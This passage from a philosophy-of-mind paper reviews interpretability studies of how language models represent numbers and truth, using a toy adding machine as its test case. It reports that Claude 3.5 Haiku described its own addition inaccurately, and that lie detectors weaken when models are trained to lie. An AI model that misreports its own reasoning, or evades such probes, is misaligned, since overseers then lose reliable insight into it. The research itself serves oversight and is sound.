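RING's circle is an example of this if we ignore the numerals. Multiplying every state's number by 3 changes the content of state 30 but not which of the machine's additions are correct. Switching from remainders to sums does change which are correct. RING made no errors in training if state 30 and the other answer states represent remainders, and 100 if they represent sums.

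## Number representations in language models: what has been measured

Real language models also arrange their states for numbers in circles. To find out whether structure and success ever disagree in these models, as they do in RING, we need to know how the states are arranged, how the model uses them and what counts as success for it.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numerals. It processes them in a series of layers and gives each possible next token a probability. At every layer, each token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer works on. The vehicles in these studies are activations or parts of them. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's activation separately.

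### Measuring structure and measuring use

Researchers often look for structure in a model by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a well-known case, Othello-GPT. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained this model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Their probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

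A probe can also look for a particular shape. A circular probe searches for two directions in the activations along which the number n lies at the angle

360° × n / T,

where T is the circle's period. RING's circle has a period of 100, because adding 100 leads back to the same state. Researchers can also apply a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into regular waves and shows which periods are strong.

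To find out what information a model uses, researchers change an activation while the model runs and observe the output. Ablation removes part of an activation, and patching replaces it with the corresponding part from a run on another prompt (the text the model receives). In Othello-GPT, a researcher could edit the activation so that the probe classifies a black square as white, then check whether the model's moves are legal on the edited board.

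A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that recovers only the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations, then computes the board using rules of Othello it learned in its own training. This probe would be accurate even if Othello-GPT did not represent the board.

A regular pattern in the activations is even weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model it examined. The same waves appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, and in an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than that of a transformer (the usual design for language models) trained on the same text, yet a probe for the last digit scored about 0 on the LSTM and 85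 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Their explanation is mathematical. Sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit. How well a direction v in the activations separates the groups depends on the ratio

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v),

where S_B measures how far apart the groups' averages are and S_W measures how widely the members of each group are scattered. A wave with period 10 guarantees that the averages differ. If the scatter is large enough, the groups still overlap, and no linear probe can tell them apart.

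Interventions have the opposite limitation. Silencing BAND's cells 40 to 79 would stop it from pressing its lever, but would not show that their order makes no difference. To find out whether a model uses a structure, researchers also have to change the relations among its states, as in Artiga's test.

### Circles that repeat every hundred

Researchers first found number circles in very small networks trained on modular addition, the kind of addition that RING's circle performs. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces the discovery to Liu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that one-layer transformers could solve new problems once they had learned circular representations. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed that such networks add by combining angles, like moving the hand of a clock. Zhong and colleagues named this the "Clock" algorithm the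 same year, but found that another method, "Pizza", better described some networks.

In all these networks the correct answer during training was the remainder. The structure-based and success-based contents are therefore the same, "the sum leaves remainder *n*". The networks resemble a version of RING whose checker compares only the last two digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three language models on ordinary addition, using all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model's activation for a number *a* fitted a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 360° × *a* / T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix because *a* moves along a line while the sines and cosines go round circles.

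To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number and patched in a state for the right one. They then measured how far the model's score for the correct sum rose:

| What they patched in | Rise in the score for the correct sum |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
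| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the shape is not flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from the activations harmed GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. On some other tasks (whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation), the nine directions of greatest variation worked better than the helix, which suggests that the activations contain structure that the helix does not capture.

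Kantamneni and Tegmark think all three models use a form of the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention layers copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and the evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that GPT-J uses the helices than they give about how it uses the relations among them. On Shea's theory, how it uses those relations is what matters.

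The periods have a consequence that bears directly on RING. The numbers 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so none of the four circles can distinguish a sum of 30 from a sum of 130:

| Part of the representation | Position of 30 | Position of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | 0° | 0° |
| Circle with period 100 | 108° | 108° |
| Circle with period 200 | 54° | 234° |
| Line | 30 | 130 |

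The line can distinguish two numbers that differ by 100, and so could a circle with period 200, which puts them on opposite sides. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of the neurons that write GPT-J's answer raise and lower the scores of possible answers with a period of 200. They suggest that this separates numbers below 100 from larger ones. Circles without the line gave a good result when patched in for the first number in the problem, but that number is never above 99, so the result doesn't show that the line is unnecessary.

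The structure-based content of each circle is a remainder, while the success-based content of the whole representation is the sum, so the circles and the whole seem to have different roles within one activation. GPT-J does not seem to rely on the four circles alone. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. If it used only the circles, it should often be wrong by exactly 100, as RING is.

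An answer that is wrong by 10 still has the right last digit. Answers were not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the units required carrying, which suggests that a failure to carry is not the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final layers, which tend to raise the scores of numbers 10 apart at the same time. If they are right, the helix may correctly represent the sum even when GPT-J prints a different number. In RING, by contrast, the printer always prints the numeral that goes with the state.

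### Parts that share the work

Other studies look for a separate representation of each digit in a number. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained a circular probe for each digit on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B activations for numbers up to 2,000. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Accuracy was at most about 20% in most other bases, and a single circular probe for the whole number was correct less than 1% of the time. Llama has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so its tokenization alone doesn't explain why its activations separate the digits.

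The models' mistakes are consistent with this. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and Llama is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In 5,000 additions of seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. It was also no better at identifying the larger of two numbers when they differed in the hundreds digit (92% correct) than when they differed in the units digit (94%). A system that placed numbers along a line should do much better when the hundreds digit differs.

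Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. They asked it to add 0 to a number and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should shift the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens digit. About half the answers were close to the intended number. The rates of exact answers are well above the 0.1% expected by chance, but far below the probes' 91%. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may pass on some of the information before the layer they edited.

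For a digit circle, the structure-based content is something like "the tens digit is 7", while success requires the whole number. The digits together determine the number, so each circle again supplies part of the content needed for success. When Llama answers 823 instead of 833, the parts for the hundreds and units can be correct while the part for the tens is wrong.

However, the probes do not determine the structure-based content precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 100 places the numbers from 70 to 79 between 252° and 284°, while Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit places them all at 252°. A probe for either shape could draw on much the same activity, so the vehicle might represent "the tens digit is 7" or "the last two digits are about 75".

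*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows the division of labour most clearly. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method. Researchers train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable thing, and then trace how the features affect one another.

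For 36 + 59, the tracing revealed two main paths. One computes the approximate size of the sum and includes a feature that responds to sums near 92. The other computes the last digit. In this second path, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave a description of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This doesn't match the traced paths, so the model's explanation is not good evidence of what its states represent.

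Neither path needs to represent the whole sum. The last-digit feature should also be active for 26 + 59, which is 85, so the content "the sum is 95" would be false in that case even though the feature contributes the correct last digit. Its structure-based content is "the sum ends in 5", which also describes what it contributes to a correct answer. The two paths together have the success-based content "the sum is 95".

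The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 36 + 59 = 95, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The original feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45. All these uses need the last digit, while the rest of the number comes from elsewhere. Bergman's test looks for a condition that all of a state's uses require, so by this test the content is again about the last digit.

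This evidence is limited because the second network imitates the model imperfectly, and the researchers report that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But a 2024 study of a version of GPT-2, described in *Close enough?* (2026), also found separate mechanisms, with MLPs approximating the size of the answer and attention layers dealing with remainders. GPT-J does not seem to divide the work this way, because its MLPs build the helix for the sum, including both the circles and the line.

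### A circle that the model does not add with

Llama-3.1-8B also arranges the months of the year in a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when the model is asked "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. RING would instead move six steps round the circle.

Each item of information is carried by a specific part of the activation. Swapping these parts between prompts showed that an MLP in layer 18 combines the month with the number of months to add. At the token where this happens, a circular probe could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25. The circle for the month named in the question was present throughout, but at a different token.

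They then patched states from one task into another. Patching the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Patching the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. Across tests of this second kind, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

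Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, do most of the addition. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but no group has the period of 12 that months would require.

The structure-based content of the layer 18 state is therefore "the sum is 14", which entails the success-based content for the whole task, "the month is February". Llama's states differ for sums of 9 and 21, even though both lead to September. A theorist who gave the layer 18 state only the content "the month is September" would miss this difference. RING is the reverse case, because its circle represents 30 and 130 alike when success requires telling them apart.

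The evidence again suggests two states with different roles, an earlier one that represents the sum and a later one that represents the month. This distinction also helps to locate mistakes. For example, Llama answers incorrectly when asked which month is 20 months after October. October is month 10, so the sum is 30, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 12, and the correct answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched states from such wrongly answered questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the earlier state was correct, and the error occurred when the model converted the sum to a month.

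The answers that were 100 too high are the closest these studies come to RING. Patching the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem made both 14 and 114 more likely, and 114 sometimes came out ahead. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months, because the sums are always small. The largest sum in their questions was 12 + 24 = 36. "The sum is 14" and "the sum leaves remainder 14 when divided by 100" were therefore true in the same cases, as in a version of RING that trains only on sums below 100. One can be true without the other only when a researcher moves the state into a task where sums can reach 100, so this potential conflict causes no mistakes about months.

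Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not generalise beyond Llama-3.1-8B. All the studies that trace how language models add numbers concern models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may add differently.

### Correspondences that are by-products

The circle of months shows that a model can contain a structure without using it for an obvious task. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a correspondence can fix content only if the model exploits it, in a sense of "exploits" adapted from Shea.

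A correspondence might fail this test because it is a coincidence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and other properties. Many reported similarities between different models disappeared after a correction for this.

Williams's other explanation is that the correspondence is a by-product of another. In some language models, the activations for colour words mirror how similar the colours look, even though the models have never been exposed to colours. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, and a model might exploit the match between its states and how the words are used. Its states would then match the colours only because the word use does.

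Number representations raise the same problem, and experiments by Fu and colleagues help to distinguish the possibilities. They replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies. Models trained on this text still represented numbers with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, but a probe could no longer find the last digit. So these waves can arise just because people write some numbers, presumably round ones, more often than others.

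A model learns about last digits partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby, not just from frequency. On the same scale from chance to perfect, the probe scored 85.4 for a model trained on the original text, 28.8 when the researchers moved sequences of numbers into unrelated passages, and 45.0 when the model never saw two numbers together. But these are all facts about text, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses a match with arithmetic or only a match with how people write numbers.

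Williams proposes an intervention to decide such questions. Researchers would adjust a model's states to fit the world more closely, separately adjust them to fit the statistics of text more closely, and compare the effects on success. This works only where the world and the statistics of text differ. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital.

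A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues comes close to this test. They shifted the activations for city names away from the cities' real locations, and the models became worse at saying which country each city was in. But the researchers did not test the rival correspondence with text. They also counted true answers as successes, which Williams thinks was the wrong standard for models trained only to predict text.

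Feucht and colleagues compare rival interpretations more directly. Patching the layer 18 state into an addition problem produced 14 for one question about months and 2 for another, though both questions had the same answer. A state that encoded only a position in the cycle of months should not have done this. The result shows which relation the state preserves, but not whether the model's success comes from matching arithmetic or from matching written sums, since these nearly always agree.

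### What counts as success

A checker that compares whole sums determines what counts as success for RING. A language model first trains on next-token prediction, which adjusts the model according to the probability it gave to the actual next token. According to Williams, success at this stage is producing a probable continuation. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard. "Warsaw" is then a false answer to a question about the capital, but it still successfully predicts what people will write.

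In a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, "two plus two makes" may well continue with "five". A model that predicts "five" there succeeds at predicting text. It might do so using a state that correctly represents the sum as 4, since that state could help it recognise that the passage is about a false sum.

Developers train many models further by rewarding whole answers. In one version, people rate answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Williams argues that this can make truth part of what counts as success, since raters prefer some answers because they are true. For mathematics and code, developers more often use verified rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a verification function replaces human feedback, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls this the "de facto method" wherever a program can check the answer.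 *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

Williams does not discuss verified rewards, but the same reasoning applies to them more simply. A verified reward function works like RING's checker. If it compares whole sums, 130 is the only successful answer to 60 + 70, whatever people usually write. For most sums, people usually write the correct answer, so the rewarded answer and the usual one differ only where written answers are often wrong or where the text is not meant to state the truth.

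Verified rewards also give less specific feedback about intermediate steps than next-token prediction does, which compares each token with the one that actually came next. In the method described in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), every token in a response receives the same reward. If a model writes "60 + 70 = 120" in its working but still reaches the correct final answer, the reward strengthens the false step along with the rest. Over many problems, false steps should lead to wrong answers more often than true ones do. But on a theory that derives content from rewards, only the final answer counts directly, and a state used in the working gets its content from how it usually helps to reach that answer.

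The way a model divides numbers into tokens can matter as much as the kind of reward. Fu and colleagues trained small transformers on nothing but addition, with a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. For longer numbers, each token of the answer must satisfy

answer token = (first token + second token + carry) modulo 1000.

In 123,456,700 + 111,111,800 = 234,568,500, the last token is 500, the remainder when 700 + 800 is divided by 1,000. A network must produce this remainder to get the token right. Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits consistently developed states from which a probe could read the last digit almost perfectly.

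In networks trained only on sums up to 999, the representations varied with the training method and the random starting point, and probes for the last digit did little better than chance. Fu and colleagues point out that these sums have the same answers under addition modulo 1000 and modulo 1111. Training RING only on small sums creates the same kind of ambiguity, but RING has a circle that favours one reading, and these networks did not reliably develop any such structure.

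Verified rewards would change what counts as success for the longer sums. Under next-token prediction, 500 is a success whatever the other tokens are, while a verified reward requires the whole of 234,568,500. On Shea's theory, the state behind the last token could still represent a remainder rather than the whole sum, because it helps produce the full answer by supplying the last three digits. RING's state 30 has the same role once an engineer adds the part that prints a "1".

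None of these studies compares the same model before and after training with verified rewards, so they don't show whether this training changes the circles or only how later layers use them. On a success-based theory, the contents could change even if the circles stayed the same. If a model learned its number states by predicting text and kept them because they helped it earn verified rewards, a theorist would have to decide how much each stage of training counts toward their content.

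## What each option means for interpretability labels

The studies of number representations look for particular shapes, such as circles. Most interpretability labels come from a more general procedure that can describe thousands of parts of a model without anyone guessing beforehand what they represent. The procedure uses some facts about each part and ignores others, so it favours one kind of content.

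### How researchers make labels

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. As Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, it approximates the model's activation φ(x) for a token x as a sum of fixed directions:

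φ(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ.

Here b is a constant, d₁ is the first feature's direction, and f₁(x) is that feature's strength for token x. An autoencoder may have more than 100,000 features, but training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active for each token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

A language model then writes the labels. In a protocol described in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers measure a feature's strength across 50,000 fragments of web text. They show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments in which the feature is strongest, and GPT-4 suggests what makes it active. GPT-3.5 uses this label to predict the feature's strength on each token of ten more fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

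This kind of scoring is called simulation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compare it with three others. In detection, a language model reads the label and picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens fit the label. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activity occurs only with the concept in the label. All four scores depend on when the feature is active, not on whether its activity helps the model succeed.

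### Which content the procedure favours

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature that is active exactly when RING outputs state 30. Researchers score two labels for it on all 10,000 pairs of numbers, 100 of which lead to state 30. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active cases that a label covers and the share of inactive cases that it excludes.

| Label | Active cases identified | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with activity |
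|---|---|---|---|
| "The sum leaves remainder 30" | 100 of 100 | 100% | 1.00 |
| "The sum is 30" | 31 of 100 | 65.5% | 0.55 |

The remainder scores much higher. Neander's rule gives the same content for a similar reason, since both the scores and the rule depend on what the machine responds to. The rewards, which favour the sum on Papineau's and Shea's theories, don't affect the scores.

Under this procedure, BAND's label would be the range of numbers that triggers its state, whether that is 40 to 79, 40 to 89 or 50 to 89. The order of its cells would not affect the label, so structure does not automatically determine the label.

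The result also depends on which examples the labelling model sees. Suppose researchers draw new problems in the same proportions as in training, and a tenth of those that lead to state 30 have a sum of 130. The chance that the five problems shown to the labelling model all have a sum of 30 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that the five problems used for scoring all have a sum of 30 as well is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So "the sum is 30" could get a perfect score about a third of the time, because the sample contains no counterexample.

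Some newer methods also look at how a feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) strengthens a feature artificially and records which words become more likely. One feature in the paper is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it makes the model more likely to mention war. The feature seems to promote phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which we couldn't infer from either fact alone.

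Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether sentences written to fit a label activate the feature, and whether a judge can use the label to recognise text that the model wrote while the feature was strengthened. Labels based on inputs usually did better on the first test, and labels based on outputs usually did better on the second. Combining the two kinds of information generally gave the best results.

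A combined label for RING would be "active when the sum leaves remainder 30, and makes the machine print 30". This label still omits when printing "30" succeeds, which depends on the checker, so a labeller who wants the success-based content has to know what training rewarded.

#### How far to trust the scores

Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text, the sample of examples, the labelling model and the wording of labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For the simulation, detection and purity scores, the ten best-scoring features from one random sample overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Detection was the most stable score overall, while fuzzing was unreliable even when the researchers only paraphrased the label.

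A test may also be possible to score well on without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their labels. Most of the active examples centred on the token where the feature was strongest. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 98%, compared with 84% for language models that had read the labels. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. When Chen instead assumed random marks for the inactive examples, the rule scored 88%.

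A label can still contain real information about when a feature is active, even if its published score is a poor measure of how much. The language models rarely followed this shortcut in the few cases that could reveal it. Chen also tested one scorer on ordinary text without the centring. Its predictions correlated at 0.33 with the features' real activity when it used the right labels, and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled them.

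### RING's errors under each label

Researchers who know about both the remainder and the rewards could write RING's label in three ways, one for each option. For the state numbered *n*, over the 1,000 training problems, the results are:

| Kind of label | What the label contains | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | "The sum leaves remainder *n* or the sum is *n*" | 0 (0%) |
| Two-part | "The sum leaves remainder *n*" and, separately, "the sum is *n*" | 0 (0%) for the remainder and 100 (10%) for the sum |
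| Indeterminate | One of these two contents, with no fact about which | Between 0 and 100 (0% to 10%), with no single figure |

If all of RING's states have to be read in the same way, the error rate is 0% on one reading and 10% on the other. Averaging the last row to get 5% would be wrong on both readings. An intermediate rate is possible only if some states represent remainders while others represent sums.

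An indeterminate label can sometimes give an exact error rate, as it does in BAND. If the numbers from 40 to 89 trigger BAND's state equally often, the error rate is 20% on either reading, although no single occurrence of the state is false on both. With a disjunctive label, the error rate would be 0%.

#### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The options differ more when RING is given all 10,000 pairs. The remainder predicts every numeral RING prints, and the sum predicts which 5,050 answers earn a reward. A two-part label gives both predictions. An indeterminate label also gives both, because it lists the same two candidates, but the possible error rate now ranges from 0% to 49.5%.

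The disjunctive label predicts the numerals just as well, because it is equivalent to the remainder. But someone could misread it as evidence of reliability. If they saw that the label was true in every training problem and that 90% of the answers earned a reward, they might expect about 9,000 rewards from the new problems, whereas RING would earn 5,050.

#### Reporting that a model is wrong

Suppose a monitor alerts an operator whenever RING's answer state is incorrect. With the disjunctive label, it would miss all 100 unrewarded answers in training. With the two-part label, it would catch all of them by using the sum. It could also report that the remainder was right, so an engineer would know that the circle was not worn. The alert has to name the false part of the label, since "the state is wrong" would be true of only one part.

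With the indeterminate label, the operator has to choose a rule for alerts. A rule that flags only states that are false on both readings would catch none of the 100, because none of them is false on both. A rule that flags every state that is not true on both would catch all 100. But for BAND, this second rule would also flag the numbers 80 to 89, when pressing the lever earns a reward. If the numbers 40 to 89 were equally common, half of all the alerts would be false.

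### Labels that only look disjunctive

A label with "or" often doesn't indicate disjunctive content. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A neuron can behave like this because of superposition. It then belongs to two larger patterns of activity, one for each topic, and the rest of the pattern shows which topic is present. Later parts of the model can respond differently to the two patterns, so "Socrates or Los Angeles" describes a shared component and not the content of a vehicle. RING is different because 10 + 20 and 60 + 70 lead to the same answer state, so nothing later in the machine can respond to them differently.

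Some researchers remove mixed features before they study labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) prompts a language model to reject features with unrelated meanings and to accept a list of terms only if they describe one unified property. This is close to Shea's requirement that a state raise the probability of a condition for a single reason. RING's feature would pass, because leaving remainder 30 is one property.

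Feature absorption creates gaps in what a feature covers. Zhang and Wang mention that SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, checks for this problem among others. Suppose one feature is for sums that end in 0 and another is for the sum 30. Training favours a small number of active features, so the direction of the "30" feature may come to include the direction for "ends in 0". The general feature then stays inactive when the sum is 30, because the "30" feature already supplies the "ends in 0" direction.

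An accurate label for the general feature would be "the sum ends in 0, except 30". To cover every sum that ends in 0, a researcher would have to say that either the general feature or the one for 30 is active. But this disjunction is between two features of the autoencoder. The language model itself may have one direction for all sums that end in 0, with no exception and no disjunctive content.

The label may also be a bad description. If all five fragments shown to the labelling model mention Socrates, the label will omit Los Angeles. Random testing may not reveal the omission. In Zhang and Wang's example, the feature is active for only about 0.01% of tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no activity. A labelling model can also write "cats or lions" for a feature that responds to every kind of cat. More examples would correct either label, but more examples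 of RING's behaviour would not settle the dispute about state 30.

Bad descriptions are a particular problem for the features that contribute most to the activations. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that these features were systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

### Do truth probes find truth?

Researchers would like to label part of a model "this statement is true" so that they could compare what the model represents with what it writes. They look for such a part by training probes on the model's activations for true and false statements. A successful probe may be detecting a representation of truth, or of something correlated with truth.

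Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier probe of this kind using LLaMA 30b. The probe classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53–60%.

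They also tested a method that needs no true/false labels. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one of the two close to 1. These probes met both requirements but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Most had apparently learned to recognise which sentence contained the negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training would not remove the underlying problem. Let P be any property of sentences, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

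Pr(x is true or has P) + Pr(x is false and lacks P) = 1.

A probe for "true or commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for "true". Their list of possible rivals also includes "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true and contains no negation". These are rival hypotheses about what a probe has found, and we can test them with sentences that fit one but not another. That such rivals exist is no reason to think that the model has a state with disjunctive content.

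#### Later tests

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, negation caused errors mainly in the early layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would make exactly this mistake. In the middle layers, the probes also worked on negated statements.

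The arithmetic data from Poulis and colleagues leave open another interpretation, that the probe checks only the last two digits of an answer. The false equations change the correct answer by between 1 and 10, so their last two digits are always wrong. A probe that checked only those digits would do as well on these data as one that checked the whole answer. An equation such as 60 + 70 = 30 would distinguish between them, because it is false but has the right last two digits.

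In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the model changed its answer to agree with the user.

The probes scored about the same on another test, in which the user asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for honesty near 1, so these probes seem to have followed neither. A probe trained on all the data did well on every test, which suggests that a general direction for truth exists but that narrower training does not find it.

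But the model may not use the general direction. When Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers grew by 0.05 on average. Shifting them along the general direction reduced the gap by 0.07. They point out that all the questions were factual, which may have favoured the specific directions. If the result holds more widely, the general direction could be useful for monitoring without being a representation the model uses to answer.

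Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this possibility with an investor's uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who holds that a representation must carry information about a property, be used by the system, and be capable of misrepresenting the property. Truth probes provide good evidence that a representation carries information but much weaker evidence that the system uses the representation.

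Even a probe that passed all these tests might have found something other than truth. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), the "truth" that models encode is consistency with most of the training examples. For most simple facts, this consistency coincides with truth. Where it doesn't, as in Williams's example of the Polish capital, a model trained only to predict text succeeds by following the texts. On a success-based theory, the content would then be closer to "most texts agree with this" than to "this is true".

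*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some models have a consistent truth direction, and that this depends on how capable the model is. *Did you lie* describes a similar pattern for lie detectors, which work better on more capable models when a prompt tells the model to lie. But when researchers trained 13 models to lie, every detector based on activations became much less accurate. These detectors therefore seem to respond partly to the instruction to lie, and not just to the difference between what the model believes and what it writes.

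The early probes tracked something correlated with truth. Later probes come closer to tracking truth itself for simple factual statements, but nobody has yet shown that these probes detect a state whose content is truth.

### More than one answer that fits

Interpretability methods often produce several answers that fit the same model. Van der Ben and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random values. Ying and colleagues found five orthogonal directions that each separated true from false statements with high accuracy in every domain they tested.

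Neither result shows that a state has indeterminate content. Two autoencoders divide the same activation into different parts, so their labels describe different candidate vehicles. The labels could all be accurate, just as a sentence can be correctly divided into words or syllables. The five truth directions are also separate candidate vehicles. Each could represent truth, or the model might use only one, and we could find out by testing how the model uses them.

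If researchers place no limit on the probe, they get too many answers. A probe that could do arithmetic might read 60 and 70 from a recording of RING and report 130, like the imagined probe that worked out the Othello board for itself. A second probe could report the remainder from the same recording, so neither probe's success would settle what state 30 represents.

Non-uniqueness is evidence of indeterminacy only if the rival answers concern the same vehicle and no relevant experiment would rule any of them out. "The statement is true" and "the city and country belong together" were rivals until researchers tested negated statements, so the earlier evidence was insufficient. RING's two contents are harder to separate because we already know how the machine works, what it does and what its checker rewarded. Anyone who still cannot choose between them needs a theory of which of these facts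 fix content. If no such theory is correct, the content is indeterminate. Researchers are still far from knowing all the facts about language models that such a theory might use.

### Labels without claims about content

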